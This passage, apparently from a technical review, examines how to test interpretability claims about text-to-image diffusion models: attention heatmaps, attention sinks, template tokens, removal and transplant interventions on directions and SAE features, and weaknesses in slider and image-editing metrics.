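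The test also favours the information measure, which is computed by dropping the word and seeing how the noise prediction changes. The test consists of dropping the word and seeing how the image changes, so the measure is in effect a shortened version of the experiment it is supposed to predict. Attention heatmaps are computed from runs that include the word. The information measure is therefore the more suitable tool for predicting the effect of an edit, but its advantage weakens the result as evidence that attention is an unusually bad explanation.

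Even with this advantage, the measure reached only 0.34. Generation takes many steps, and a small change in the first one can alter the whole picture. In one of the paper's examples, the change stayed in one place, so the pixel-by-pixel correlations were high, at 0.73 for information and 0.77 for attention. In another, a single word changed the entire image, and the correlations were 0.25 and −0.21. Kong and colleagues found that a low information score reliably indicated that dropping the word would do little, but a high score did not reliably show where the change would occur.

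#### What the segmentation scores depend on

The same study gives another reason not to read much into small differences in mIoU. Attention maps reached their highest mIoU, 37.9%, when Kong and colleagues ran a single step on a photograph with almost no noise added. The model had almost nothing left to generate at that point, so the map could not have shown how the word shaped the picture. Attention weights seem to be useful for locating an object that is already there.

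The score at 50 steps rose from 34.5% to 42.5% when the researchers changed how they added noise while collecting the attention maps. This increase is several times the gap between attention and information. For each method, they also chose the threshold that gave the highest mIoU on the test images, so all these scores are best cases.

Scores from different studies are even less comparable. DAAM scored 34.5% in this study, far below the 60.7% that Tang and colleagues reported with a closely related model. They used images generated from the prompts, while this study used captioned photographs. The objects in the photographs are also smaller, so marking the whole image scored 14.9%, compared with 21.1% in their study.

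#### When two words do the same job

Removing words one at a time can hide their effect when either word alone is usually enough to produce the object. In the hospital example, suppose a bed appears in 95% of images when the prompt contains both "hospital" and "bed", in 93% without "bed", in 90% without "hospital", and in 10% without either (invented numbers). Removing "bed" lowers the rate by 2 percentage points and removing "hospital" lowers it by 5, so neither word seems to matter, but removing both lowers it by 85.

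One remedy is to average a word's effect with the other word present and with it absent. "Bed" adds 2 points when "hospital" is present and 80 when it is absent, for an average of 41. "Hospital" adds 5 points when "bed" is present and 83 when it is absent, for an average of 44. The two averages sum to 85 points, the full effect of both words. Each average is the word's Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit between contributors. Calculating it requires images for every combination of the words, which takes four prompts for two words and 1,024 for ten.

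The single-word test is still the right way to predict what happens if a user deletes "bed". The average is a better test of whether "bed" contributed to the picture, and by that standard the highlight on the bed in the attention map was not a mistake.

### Blocking the most-attended tokens

Instead of changing the prompt, a researcher can leave it alone and block attention to chosen tokens inside the model. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* did this with the tokens that attract the most attention. Its measure of a token's share is

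mⱼ = (1/N) · Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention that position i pays to token j, and N is the number of positions. In Stable Diffusion 3, text and image tokens attend to each other in a single sequence of more than 4,200 tokens. In a middle layer, the top token received an average of 9.5% of all attention, about 400 times an even share. To block a token, the researchers subtracted 10,000 from its scores before the softmax, which reduces its weight to practically zero.

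As mentioned earlier, blocking the top token on 553 prompts left the CLIP score within the margin of 0.002. A separate test compared sinks with random tokens. It used 64 prompts and a harsher form of blocking, in which all heads lost the same tokens:

| Tokens blocked | LPIPS, sinks | LPIPS, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.436 | 0.104 |

Blocking the top token changed the image more than six times as much as blocking a random one. High attention therefore predicted a large visible change, but not a worse match with the prompt.

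However, the study's two main findings come from different experiments. In the harsher test, the interval for the CLIP score ran from −0.003 to +0.002, which extends past the margin, so this test can't rule out a small loss of alignment. When the researchers blocked 10 or 50 tokens, a preference model gave images lower scores if the blocked tokens were sinks than if they were random. The difference was 0.005 for 10 tokens and 0.020 for 50, while the CLIP score still didn't clearly change.

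The random tokens may also be too weak a control. All but one of the 48,000 recorded sinks were text tokens, while most of the sequence is image patches. If the researchers drew the random tokens from the whole sequence, they were mostly comparing text tokens with patches. In another experiment, blocking only the text sinks gave an LPIPS of 0.160, compared with 0.037 for blocking only the most-attended image tokens, so the type of token clearly matters. Random text tokens would be a stricter control.

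The most important limit for testing heatmaps is that the sinks may not be content words. They are mostly near the start of the text part of the sequence, and the researchers left it to future work to determine whether they are padding, punctuation or words such as "dog". If they are padding, we would expect the dog to remain in the image after they are blocked, so the result is not evidence against a heatmap for "dog". Testing that heatmap would require blocking the "dog" token itself. The result does count against the more general assumption that the tokens with the most attention supply the content of the image.

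The researchers also blocked attention in only one to three layers. The tokens could still affect the image through the other layers, so a small effect doesn't show that the tokens are unnecessary.

### Template tokens in Qwen-Image

A 2026 study of Qwen-Image, a newer diffusion transformer, did identify the tokens that attract the most attention. Qwen-Image encodes prompts with a vision-language model, which wraps each prompt in a chat template. The last five tokens of the template, including a marker that closes the user's turn, reach the image generator with the prompt. These five tokens are the same for every prompt.

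For the prompt "An apple", Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, found that image positions gave 23% of their attention to the five template tokens and only 2% to the two words. The remaining 75% went to other image positions. The template's share of the attention paid to text depends strongly on the length of the prompt:

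| Prompts | Average length of prompt, in tokens | Template tokens' share of attention to text | Attention per template token, relative to a prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 7.9 | 76% | 6.4 times |
| Qwen-Image-Bench (Chinese) | 60.5 | 36% | 6.2 times |
| DPG-Bench | 82.1 | 29% | 7.2 times |

The template as a whole therefore receives most of the attention to text only when the prompt is short, but each template token receives far more attention than a typical prompt token in all three sets.

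The template tokens carry little meaning when they enter the image generator. Li and colleagues generated images from the words of one prompt and the template tokens of another, and the images matched the words. They also averaged the template tokens over 100 prompts and substituted the average for the template tokens of 40 other prompts. The median similarity between the resulting images and the originals was 0.99, though the mean was 0.93 because a few images changed considerably.

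By the researchers' account, the template tokens start out almost empty but later help the generator preserve the identity of an object, such as an apple. The first block of the transformer transfers meaning from the prompt words to the image positions. In the second block, the template tokens pick up the object's identity from the image, and later blocks read it from them.

If this is right, any heatmap that sums attention to a word over all layers would be misleading. Most of the sum for "apple" would come from layers that get their information about the apple from somewhere else, and the map would omit the route through the template. Leaving template tokens out of a figure because they have no meaning themselves would hide that route completely. Li and colleagues also report that removing, during the late steps, many of the heads that attend most to prompt words lowered GenEval accuracy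 by only 1.4 points.

These findings show that a result about sinks in one model can't be assumed to hold in another. They don't contradict the results for Stable Diffusion 3, which uses text encoders without a chat template and whose sinks may have another function. The findings also show that it matters where the intervention is made. Replacing the template tokens at the input had almost no effect, which would be misleading as evidence of what those tokens do several layers later.

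### A removal test for heatmaps

An evaluator can combine these ideas into a test of any heatmap. The test has one version for claims about words and another for claims about regions, and both use seed-paired images.

To test words, start with a prompt such as "a brown dog asleep on a red sofa" and choose an outcome, such as whether a detector finds a dog. Add up each word's attention inside the outline of the dog, and rank the words by these totals. Then remove the words one at a time, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and record the outcome after each removal. Repeat this with the words in random order. The results might look like this (invented numbers, averaged over many prompts and seeds):

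| Words removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object still present, heatmap order | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Object still present, random order | 100% | 85% | 60% | 30% | 5% |

The average is 41% for the heatmap order and 56% for the random order. This 15-point gap shows that the heatmap carries some information about which words matter. But the heatmap order should also beat the obvious alternative of removing the object's own name first, because a heatmap that only ranks "dog" highest for a picture of a dog adds no information beyond the prompt.

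An evaluator can remove a word in two ways, which test different claims. Deleting it from the prompt shows what a user would see, but also changes the vectors of the remaining words, because the text encoder mixes information between them. Blocking attention to the word's tokens leaves the other vectors unchanged, but if the word is "dog", later tokens may already contain information about the dog, so it can still appear in the image even if the word was important. If deleting "dog" removes the animal and blocking it doesn't, the information probably reached the image through other tokens. The evaluator should therefore rank padding and template tokens along with the words when blocking attention.

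Claims about regions need a different intervention. Take the brightest 20% of the map for "dog" and block attention to "dog" from those positions only, in every layer and at every step. Then do the same with random regions. Scattered random pixels would be a poor comparison, because the bright region is usually one connected patch. Moving a copy of the bright region to random places in the image preserves its size and shape. If Eᵢ is the effect on prompt i, the result is

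gain = (1/n) · Σᵢ [Eᵢ(bright region) − average of Eᵢ(random regions)]

The evaluator should also block attention from positions inside the outline that a segmentation model draws around the dog. Suppose the dog disappears in 60% of images when the blocked positions come from the heatmap, 15% when they come from random regions and 58% when they come from the outline. The heatmap would then do much better than chance, but only about as well as tracing the dog in the picture. It supports the claim that attention weights reveal something about the computation only if it does better than the outline, for instance by finding positions outside the dog that affect whether the dog appears.

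The choice of outcome measure matters as much as the choice of region. Tang and colleagues avoided interventions because small changes can produce a very different image, and LPIPS would count the whole difference as an effect of the word. A detector, or a question such as "Is there a dog?", is less sensitive to changes in viewpoint or in other objects. Reporting both kinds of measure is best, since the sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 had a large effect by one and almost none by the other.

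## Testing whether the model itself uses a direction

Adding a "smile" direction can produce more smiles even if the model does not use that direction when it generates "a smiling woman". Suppose later layers produce a smile in proportion to the sum of two numbers in an activation, h₁ + h₂. The word "smiling" raises h₁ by 2, while h₂ is always 0 unless we edit the activation. Adding (0, 2) to the activation produces as much smile as adding (2, 0), but the model itself uses only h₁. For the prompt "a smiling woman", returning h₁ to its value for neutral faces would therefore remove the smile, while setting h₂ to 0 would change nothing because it is already 0.

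### Adding, removing and transplanting

Adding a direction v to the model's activations tests whether the direction is sufficient to produce the concept. For a smile direction, the evaluator adds α · v to the activations for a neutral prompt, such as "a woman", and counts how many of the generated images show a smile.

Removing tests whether the direction is necessary. The prompt now asks for a smile, and the intervention sets the activation's component along v to a neutral value:

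h′ = h − (⟨h, v⟩ − m) · v

Here v has length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the component of h along v, and m is the average component for neutral prompts. If this edit lowers the share of smiling faces from 95% to 40%, while removing random directions leaves it at 94%, the model probably needs the direction to produce smiles. Running a slider at negative strength is a different test because it can push the component below its neutral value. If the component is 2 for smiling prompts and 0 for neutral ones, subtracting 5 leaves −3, which could cause a frown even if the smile came from somewhere else.

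Transplanting uses two runs with the same starting noise and prompts that differ only in the concept. The evaluator copies the component along v from the smiling run into the neutral one:

h′_neutral = h_neutral + (⟨h_smiling, v⟩ − ⟨h_neutral, v⟩) · v

The size of the change comes from the model's own activations, so there is no strength to choose. The effect of copying the whole activation is the most that the direction could explain. If smiles appear in 10% of neutral images, 80% after copying the whole activation, and 45% after copying only the component along v, the direction accounts for (45 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 50% of the effect.

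Adding and removing can give different answers:

| Adding | Removing | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More smiles | Fewer smiles | The model uses the direction |
| More smiles | No change | The model uses another route, or has a backup |
| No change | Fewer smiles | The direction is one of several things a smile needs |
| No change | No change | The direction is irrelevant, or the layer or step is wrong |

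A large addition can succeed for the wrong reason, because it pushes activations outside their normal range, where later layers may behave in ways they otherwise would not. In a language model, for example, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*) strongly amplified a feature that responds to the word "primary", and the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from that word.

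Scaling the addition to the length of a typical activation, as Xu and colleagues do, only partly solves this problem. If activations are spread evenly over 1,280 dimensions, an addition of 15% of that length is more than five times the usual component along any one direction. A better limit is the range of ⟨h, v⟩ on prompts for the concept.

Removing a direction can make it look unnecessary even when the model normally uses it, because another part of the model may produce the smile instead. Removal can also make a direction look specific to smiles when every face depends on it, because the smile disappears along with the rest of the face. The evaluator therefore also needs to check that other attributes remain.

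### How small models place one shape above another

Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, applied such tests to attention heads. They trained small diffusion transformers from scratch on 10,000 drawings of two shapes, with captions such as "red triangle is above blue circle". One version represented each word by a fixed random vector plus its position in the caption, so the word vectors contained nothing about the neighbouring words. This made it easier to trace where information came from.

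To find candidate heads, the researchers averaged attention between categories, such as from the image positions of the first object to the relation words. This reduced more than 10 million attention maps to one number per head for each pair of categories. In the largest model, which has 144 cross-attention heads, head 8 in layer 2 had by far the highest average attention between the first object and the relation words. It was active from the first denoising step, before any object was visible, and its map for "above" was a smooth gradient, strongest at the top. Head 3 in layer 4 became active later and linked each object to its own shape word.

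The researchers then removed each head's attention to the relevant words. Removing the relation head's attention to relation words reduced the share of images with the correct relation from 67% to 33%. Removing the object head's attention to object words reduced shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. Removing other heads had little effect in either test.

The relation head clearly matters, but removing either head still left accuracy above chance. With eight possible relations, guessing would be right about 12.5% of the time, so removing the relation head eliminated about 62% of the accuracy above chance. For shapes, picking two different shapes at random from the three available would give the correct pair a third of the time, so removing the object head eliminated only about a quarter of the accuracy above chance.

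Wang and colleagues call the circuit highly concentrated because only these two heads had clear effects. But removing heads one at a time can't show this, because if either of two heads can make up for the loss of the other, both will look unimportant. Several heads linked the second object to the relation words, for instance, and they may explain why a third of the images were still correct.

In a further experiment, the researchers tested the connection between the two heads by feeding the relation head's output, together with position information, directly into the object head. Positions marked by the relation head then attended to the word "square", and this pattern was weak without the marking. The relation head's output is therefore enough to direct the object head's attention, although the experiment measured only attention and not a finished image.

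#### The same task with a different text encoder

The mechanism changed when the researchers trained the model with T5, a pretrained text encoder that mixes information between words. Masking the relation word now had little effect. Masking the first shape word lowered relation accuracy by 15%, and masking the second lowered accuracy by 50% for shape, relation and binding (giving each shape its correct colour). The vector for "circle" in "red triangle is above blue circle" apparently also contains "above". A heatmap for "above" would therefore show where the model attends to a word that matters in the first model but hardly matters in the second. Masking the end-of-sentence token ruined performance on every measure, so the model needs that token, but not specifically for spatial relations.

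The researchers also split the second shape word's vector into parts for shape, colour and relation. They subtracted the part for "lower left" and added the part for "lower right" at three times its normal size. The objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours. This is good evidence that the vector can control position, but tripling the new part may have pushed the vector outside its normal range. Replacing the old part with the new one at normal size would have been closer to a transplant.

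The models also responded differently to small changes in wording. The table shows relation accuracy in per cent for the largest version of each model, including a third trained with CLIP's text encoder. The training captions never included "the" before an object.

| Caption | Random vectors | T5 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| red triangle is above blue circle | 84 | 81 | 76 |
| red triangle is above the blue circle | 86 | 50 | 78 |
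| the red triangle is above the blue circle | 83 | 53 | 79 |

With T5, adding "the" before the second object also moved the first object to the left of the second by an average of 34 pixels in a 128-pixel image. The average should be near zero, because the test covers left and right equally. Wang and colleagues found that "the" shifts the second shape word's vector along the directions that encode relations, which would explain the error.

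They conclude that reading the relation from an object word is fragile. But the CLIP model also depends mainly on the second shape word and still performed well with "the", so the fragility must come at least partly from T5's vectors. The model with random vectors wasn't fully robust either, since its score on a stricter measure of position fell from 76% to 61% with both articles.

The CLIP version also shows why it is worth removing heads together. Screening found two relation heads in a smaller CLIP model. Removing either one alone made the layout worse, and removing both brought relation accuracy down towards chance. As with the words "hospital" and "bed", a joint loss much larger than the sum of the separate losses suggests that each can partly make up for the loss of the other.

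There is much less evidence from a full-sized model. In PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained generator, only 8 of 30 object pairs had more than trivial accuracy. When the researchers masked words in one prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", the relation word mattered most, though the nouns also carried some information. They regard this as consistent with their results, but in the small T5 model the relation word hardly mattered. They also identified three candidate heads in PixArt-Sigma, using a score computed from the weights rather than a removal test.

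### When the concept becomes fixed

A removal test can also fail because it comes too late. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, studied when a model commits to a concept. They started with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", switched to "a realistic photo of an old person" partway through, and asked a vision-language judge whether the finished image showed an old person. Repeating this at every step with 100 seeds gives a curve:

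C(t) = share of images that show the concept when the switch happens at step t

The study covered about 800 combinations of concept and context on five models. Style, weather and time of day became fixed early, age and gender around the middle, and accessories later. On SDXL, adding an accessory to the prompt 47% of the way through generation worked in 70% of images, and adding it 59% of the way through worked in 50%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the accessory had to be added earlier, at 38% and 47%, to reach the same success rates.

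The timing also depended on the context. A baby could be added later to a playground scene than to a bus stop scene, while a teenager could be added later to the bus stop. Unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, required an early switch. So there is no single correct step for testing an age direction, even within one model.

If an evaluator removes an age direction only during the last 30% of steps, the face probably already looks old, so the test will show no effect even if the direction was essential earlier. Many editing methods skip the early steps to preserve the layout, and reusing their schedule for a removal test would introduce this error. It is safer to remove the direction at every step first, then repeat the test in separate windows, such as each third of the steps. A null result in one window is still ambiguous, because the prompt continues to describe an old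 person and later steps may restore what the intervention removed.

Prompt switching also works in reverse, deleting a concept by switching from "old person" to "person". Deletion generally stopped working considerably earlier than insertion, and the researchers suggest that starting with the concept primes the model towards it. Another likely reason is that an old face still fits the prompt "a person", so the model doesn't need to change what it has drawn, whereas a young face doesn't fit "an old person". Switching to "a young person" would be a stronger test. The researchers treat deletion as a secondary measure because its results were less stable.

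Their choice of seeds is worth copying. They discarded seeds whose image already showed the concept under the neutral prompt, and used a negative prompt if too few seeds remained. A removal test instead needs seeds whose image shows the concept when nothing is removed, so that there is a concept to remove.

The curves also suggest a strong baseline for editing, which is to switch the prompt at the point of 50% success. This preserved the original better than Prompt-to-Prompt combined with an inversion method (a CLIP image similarity of 0.889 versus 0.867), and the change in the image matched the change in the prompt more closely (0.139 versus 0.098). The researchers recommend switching where success is between 50% and 70%, although at 70% the similarity had already dropped to 0.835.

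### Features that fire and features that produce

Sparse autoencoders make it easy to confuse recognising a concept with producing it, because researchers usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it. Arad and colleagues measured the two separately in the language models Gemma-2 2B and 9B. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction most favours when projected onto the model's vocabulary. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score comes from amplifying the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,":

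output score = P(with the feature amplified) − P(without)

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

Here p is the model's probability for the most likely listed token, r is that token's rank, and |V| is the vocabulary size.

The "primary" feature had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and applying it at a suitable strength produced coherent text about hair. Features rarely scored high on both measures. Most features in the first half of the network had high input scores, and most in the last third had high output scores.

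Selecting features by output score improved steering, but by less than the reported factor of two to three, which compares the new results with scores published by AxBench, an earlier benchmark. In the researchers' own runs, discarding features with output scores below 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer (1.9 times) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another (1.2 times). Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in AxBench. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best method. Features whose directions resemble that of a trained probe tended to steer about equally well, which suggests including related features that the usual ranking leaves out.

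One way to test whether an image generator uses a feature is to add the feature on neutral prompts, at a size it normally reaches, and count how often the concept appears. This is the equivalent of projecting a feature onto a language model's vocabulary, which isn't possible here because an image generator has no vocabulary to project onto.

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, tested whole groups of features by transplanting them. They trained SAEs on four blocks of SDXL Turbo and built a benchmark called RIEBench. It runs the model twice from the same noise, with prompts such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and "a cute little bunny with big eyes", and uses a segmentation model to outline the animals. To choose features, the researchers compare each feature's share of the total activation inside the two outlines:

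γᵢ = sᵢ(source) / Σⱼ sⱼ(source) − sᵢ(target) / Σⱼ sⱼ(target)

where sᵢ is the average activation of feature i inside the outline. They then generate the target image again, subtracting some of its own features and adding some from the source. The scores are LPIPS from the original image and CLIP similarity to the source prompt, plotted for different strengths and numbers of features.

The benchmark's 296 examples cover nine categories of edit, and all the examples passed a manual check. At a given LPIPS, SAE features reached a higher CLIP similarity than individual neurons or plain activation steering in every category except deleting an object. This is better evidence of a causal role than a gallery of patches that activate a feature, because transferring the features from one run to another changes the image. But an edit can involve many features at once, so a successful edit doesn't identify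 which of them produced the change.

When deletion failed, the object often reappeared elsewhere in the image. The intervention removed features only inside the object's outline, and the prompt still included the object, so the model could draw it in another position, which is a spatial form of backup.

Surkov and colleagues also counted how often the selection picked features from each block, and took the low count for the middle block as a sign that this block has little causal effect. But the selection formula uses only activations, so the count measures where features fire differently. The selection also seldom picked features from another block, down.2.1, although features from that block had strong effects when the researchers added them by hand. Transplanting the features of one block at a time would measure each block's effect directly.

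### Concepts that do not separate

All these tests assume that a direction for one concept can change while the rest of the image stays the same. *Concept algebra*, a method from 2023, makes this assumption explicit. It finds a small set of directions that vary with one kind of concept, such as style, and transplants only those components of the network's output:

s_edit = (I − P) · s(original prompt) + P · s(new prompt)

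Here, s is the output for a prompt at one denoising step, I is the identity matrix, and P keeps only the part of the output that lies along the chosen directions. The method requires causal separability, meaning the two kinds of concept affect the image independently.

Food often violates this condition, since boiling looks different on an egg and a potato. *Understanding the Limitations of Diffusion Concept Algebra Through Food* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2024) examines whether directions for cuisine also respond to ingredients. It compares silhouette scores before and after correcting for the mean and variance of each ingredient's vectors. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when vectors for the same cuisine lie close together and far from those for other cuisines. A large increase after the correction means that ingredients had been shifting the supposed cuisine components.

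| Test | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cuisine, prompts of the form "ingredient in region cuisine" | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Cuisine, "food in region cuisine made with ingredient" | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Changing bread to Japanese cuisine | −0.17 | 0.54 |
| Cooking technique, raw chicken | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Rewording the prompts almost removed the influence of generic ingredients, so part of the problem came from how the researchers built the directions. Bread is harder to separate from cuisine because it has strong regional associations. The cooking-technique directions have a different fault. Their low score after correction suggests that they barely distinguish the techniques.

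The images show that a transplant can appear to work while keeping features of the original food. Changing bread to Japanese cuisine produced sushi with a bread-like surface, and changing chicken to fast food produced a burger in the shape of a chicken. In other cases, the food stayed much the same while chopsticks or side dishes appeared around it. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each failure occurs. Scoring the whole image can hide such failures, because a judge asked "Is this Japanese cuisine?" might say yes to an unchanged loaf beside a pair of chopsticks. Asking about the food and its surroundings separately would show which of them the direction controls.

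## Why metrics disagree about which method works

Two correct evaluations of the same sliders can rank different methods first, even when the results appear in the same table. Ezra and colleagues compared five kinds of slider on ten image concepts, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. One is a simple baseline that takes the difference between the text embeddings of the positive and negative prompts, multiplies it by the edit strength, and adds it to the embedding of the base prompt.

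| Method | Range (higher is better) | Smoothness (lower is better) | Average LPIPS (lower is better) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeSliders | 2.85 | 0.283 | 0.018 | 3.56 |
| Concept Sliders | 2.54 | 0.276 | 0.062 | 3.11 |
| Text-embedding baseline | 0.93 | 0.285 | 0.019 | 1.62 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 0.57 | 0.257 | 0.125 | 1.24 |
| Prompt Sliders | 0.08 | 0.292 | 0.065 | 0.78 |

FreeSliders has the widest range and the lowest LPIPS, though its LPIPS is only negligibly lower than the text-embedding baseline's. Prompt-to-Prompt has the best smoothness but the worst LPIPS. Concept Sliders rank second on range and smoothness and third on LPIPS. The overall score is supposed to show which method is best.

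### What the overall score rewards

The formula is

overall score = range / (1 + LPIPS) + (1 − smoothness)

For Concept Sliders this gives 2.54/1.062 + 0.724 = 3.12, close to the published 3.11. For FreeSliders it gives 3.52 instead of 3.56, probably because the researchers scored each concept and then averaged the scores. Calculating one score from the table's averages only approximates this.

The overall score ranks the five methods in the same order as range alone. Preservation and smoothness hardly affect the result because dividing by 1 + LPIPS lowers the first term by at most 11% and the smoothness values differ by at most 0.035, while the ranges differ by almost 2.8.

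In the paper's audio benchmark, the same formula favors preservation over range. The audio distance that replaces LPIPS averages between 2.1 and 4.2, so dividing by it affects the score much more. Prompt-to-Prompt has the widest range (6.75) and FreeSliders ranks third of four (6.04), but the overall scores follow the order of preservation: 2.58 for FreeSliders, 2.20 for Concept Sliders, 1.91 for Prompt-to-Prompt and 1.78 for the text-embedding baseline. The weight given to preservation therefore depends on the units of the distance measure.

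The constant 1 in the denominator is also a choice, but the published order is fairly stable when it changes. The text-embedding baseline overtakes Concept Sliders only if the constant is below about 0.006. With a constant close to zero, the baseline would score about 49.5 and Concept Sliders about 41.7. A constant that small would also make averages over concepts unreliable. Suppose a slider has a range of 2 and an LPIPS of 0.10 on one concept, and a range of 0.1 and an LPIPS of 0.001 on another (invented numbers). The ratios are 20 and 100, so the concept on which the slider does almost nothing dominates the average.

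A useful check on any score is to calculate it for a null edit, which returns the original image. A null edit has a range, LPIPS and smoothness of 0, so the formula gives it

0 / (1 + 0) + (1 − 0) = 1.0

This score is higher than the 0.78 of Prompt Sliders, a real method. The paper lists smoothness values of 0.28 to 0.30 for sliders that left the image unchanged. With those values, a null edit would score 0.70 to 0.72, less than 0.1 below Prompt Sliders.

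The null edit gets a smoothness score because the formula adds that term even when the edit changes nothing. Multiplying the two terms instead would give the null edit a score of 0 and leave FreeSliders and Concept Sliders in first and second place.

### Methods compared at different strengths

Averages over concepts can hide reversals that come from the choice of edit strength. For the "damaged car" concept, Ezra and colleagues report these ranges:

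| Method | Default strengths | Selected strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | 0.65 | 1.37 |
| FreeSliders | 1.04 | 0.43 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 1.15 | 1.34 |

FreeSliders does better than Concept Sliders at the default strengths and clearly worse at the automatically selected ones. With 100 seeds, sampling error is unlikely to explain either gap. But at the selected strengths, Concept Sliders had an average LPIPS of 0.08 and FreeSliders 0.01, so the second column compares a strong edit with a weak one. Neither column shows which slider damages the car more for the same amount of visible change.

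An editor can also score well on preservation because it makes only weak edits. *Inverse-and-Edit* (2025) compares editors of real photographs on PIE-Bench, a benchmark of 700 images. Its metrics include directional CLIP, which measures how closely the change in CLIP's image vector matches the direction of the change from the source prompt to the target prompt. Of the four editors based on SDXL-Turbo, GNRi scored best on all four preservation metrics. But it had the lowest directional CLIP, 0.038 compared with 0.178 for the paper's own editor, and ranked last on the other two metrics of the edit and on a model of human preference. The paper attributes GNRi's preservation to its low edit strength.

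The summary column obscures this. It averages each editor's rank over nine measures, the ninth being speed, and gives GNRi 2.33, just behind TurboEdit at 2.22. A null edit shows what such an average is worth. An "editor" that returned the photograph untouched would come first on the four preservation measures and on speed. Even if it came last on the other four, its average rank would be

(5 × 1 + 4 × 5) / 9 = 2.78

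Adding this null edit to the table would push the four real editors down one place on five measures. The paper's own editor would then have the best average rank, at 2.33. The null edit would tie with TurboEdit for second at 2.78, ahead of GNRi at 2.89 and ReNoise at 4.11.

One experiment in the same paper came close to a null edit. Removing the part of the training objective that rewards a change towards the target prompt made the editor mostly reproduce its input. LPIPS improved from 0.196 to 0.076, and two other measures of similarity to the source also improved. If preservation were the only criterion, this version would have been the one to recommend.

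### Metrics that measure different things

LPIPS, often used as a general measure of edit quality, agrees with human ratings more closely on some aspects of an edit than on others. In *EditHF-1M* (2026), a large collection of human ratings of edited images, its rank correlation with those ratings was 0.48 for preservation of the source image, 0.28 for visual quality and 0.18 for how well the edit followed the instruction. LPIPS is therefore moderately good for ranking methods by preservation but poor for finding the one that makes the requested change. Object masks and word removal favoured different heatmaps for a similar reason.

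A method's average score also depends on the mix of edits in the test. *MADI* (2025) points out that image similarity measured with DINO, an image-recognition network, is typically very high for edits to one region and lower for edits to the background or the whole image. Suppose method A scores 0.95 on local edits and 0.70 on global ones, while method B scores 0.93 and 0.68 (invented numbers). A is better at both. But if one paper tests A on 20% local edits and another tests B on 80%, A's average is 0.75 and B's is 0.88. Comparing the published averages would wrongly rank B above A. Reporting results separately for each type of edit would prevent this.

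The ranking of the metrics also depends on the statistic used to measure their agreement with human ratings. Bartkowiak and colleagues compared ten ways of judging whether a generated object is the same as the one in a reference photograph. GPT-4V, used as a vision-language judge, came third by Krippendorff's alpha but seventh by rank correlation against the same human ratings. Unlike rank correlation, alpha penalises a metric for using a different scale from the raters.

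Changing the test images had a similar effect. AM-RADIO, an image encoder that combines what several others have learned, ranked ninth by alpha on the generated images but third on real photographs, where the task was to tell photographs of the same object from photographs of different ones. Someone choosing a metric from a published ranking needs to check that the test behind the ranking resembles the intended use.

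### When the method and the metric share an encoder

A method that uses an encoder to choose its edits has an advantage when the same encoder scores them. Suppose 100 candidate directions all have a true gain of 20, and the encoder's scores have errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest-scoring direction will have an error of about +12.5 on average, so its gain will appear to be about 32.5. If the encoder makes the same error when it scores the final images, the evaluation will also give about 32.5. A second encoder with unrelated errors would give about 20.

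Xu and colleagues use SigLIP 2 to find the SAE feature that best matches a text, to choose the edit strength for each image, and to score the result. The bias in finding the feature is probably smaller than in the example, because SigLIP 2 compares the text with image patches that activate the feature, not with edited images. But if SigLIP 2 wrongly scores maroon velvet as a good match for "red dress", it may retrieve a velvet feature and then give a high score to the velvet dress that feature produces.

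Choosing the strength is more directly circular, since the procedure keeps the image with the highest SigLIP 2 gain and reports that gain. This may explain why the dense reference direction had a slightly larger gain on SANA-Sprint than generating directly from the new prompt. The direction's gain was the best across several strengths for each image, while the prompt's gain came from a single attempt. Generating from the prompt had the larger gain on the other two models.

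CLIP has an even larger role in HyperTransport. It supplied the network's input, scored its images, and filtered the sentences that Maiorca and colleagues used to describe each concept. They also tried other encoders for the input and found that CLIP variants generalised best to new concepts. If they scored that comparison with CLIP, the result may partly reflect the scoring.

A method shares the most with a metric when it is trained on that metric. The editor in *Inverse-and-Edit* is trained to maximise directional CLIP, and it scored highest on it in all three groups of models. Among editors for a newer flow-based model, it scored 0.154, while its four rivals scored 0.103 to 0.123, a lead of 25% to 50%. In a human study with 200 comparisons, it won only 58.5% on how well the edit matched the prompt, counting ties as half. The margin of error was up to 7 points, so people may have seen a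 small advantage, but one much smaller than the gap in directional CLIP. The paper also measured directional CLIP with a separately trained version of CLIP, which is a sensible precaution, though different versions may share some errors.

When a method and its metric share an encoder, the result may still be correct, but confirming it independently requires a second encoder, an attribute classifier or human raters.

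### Changes that a metric cannot detect

In the same human study, only the automatic measures of preservation disagreed with people. The table compares the paper's editor with UniEdit-Flow, its closest rival. PSNR measures pixel error, SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and structure distance measures changes in layout. The human preference shares come from 50 comparisons.

| Measure | Paper's editor | UniEdit-Flow |
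|---|---|---|
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.051 | 0.055 |
| Structure distance (lower is better) | 12.8 | 9.3 |
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.904 | 0.917 |
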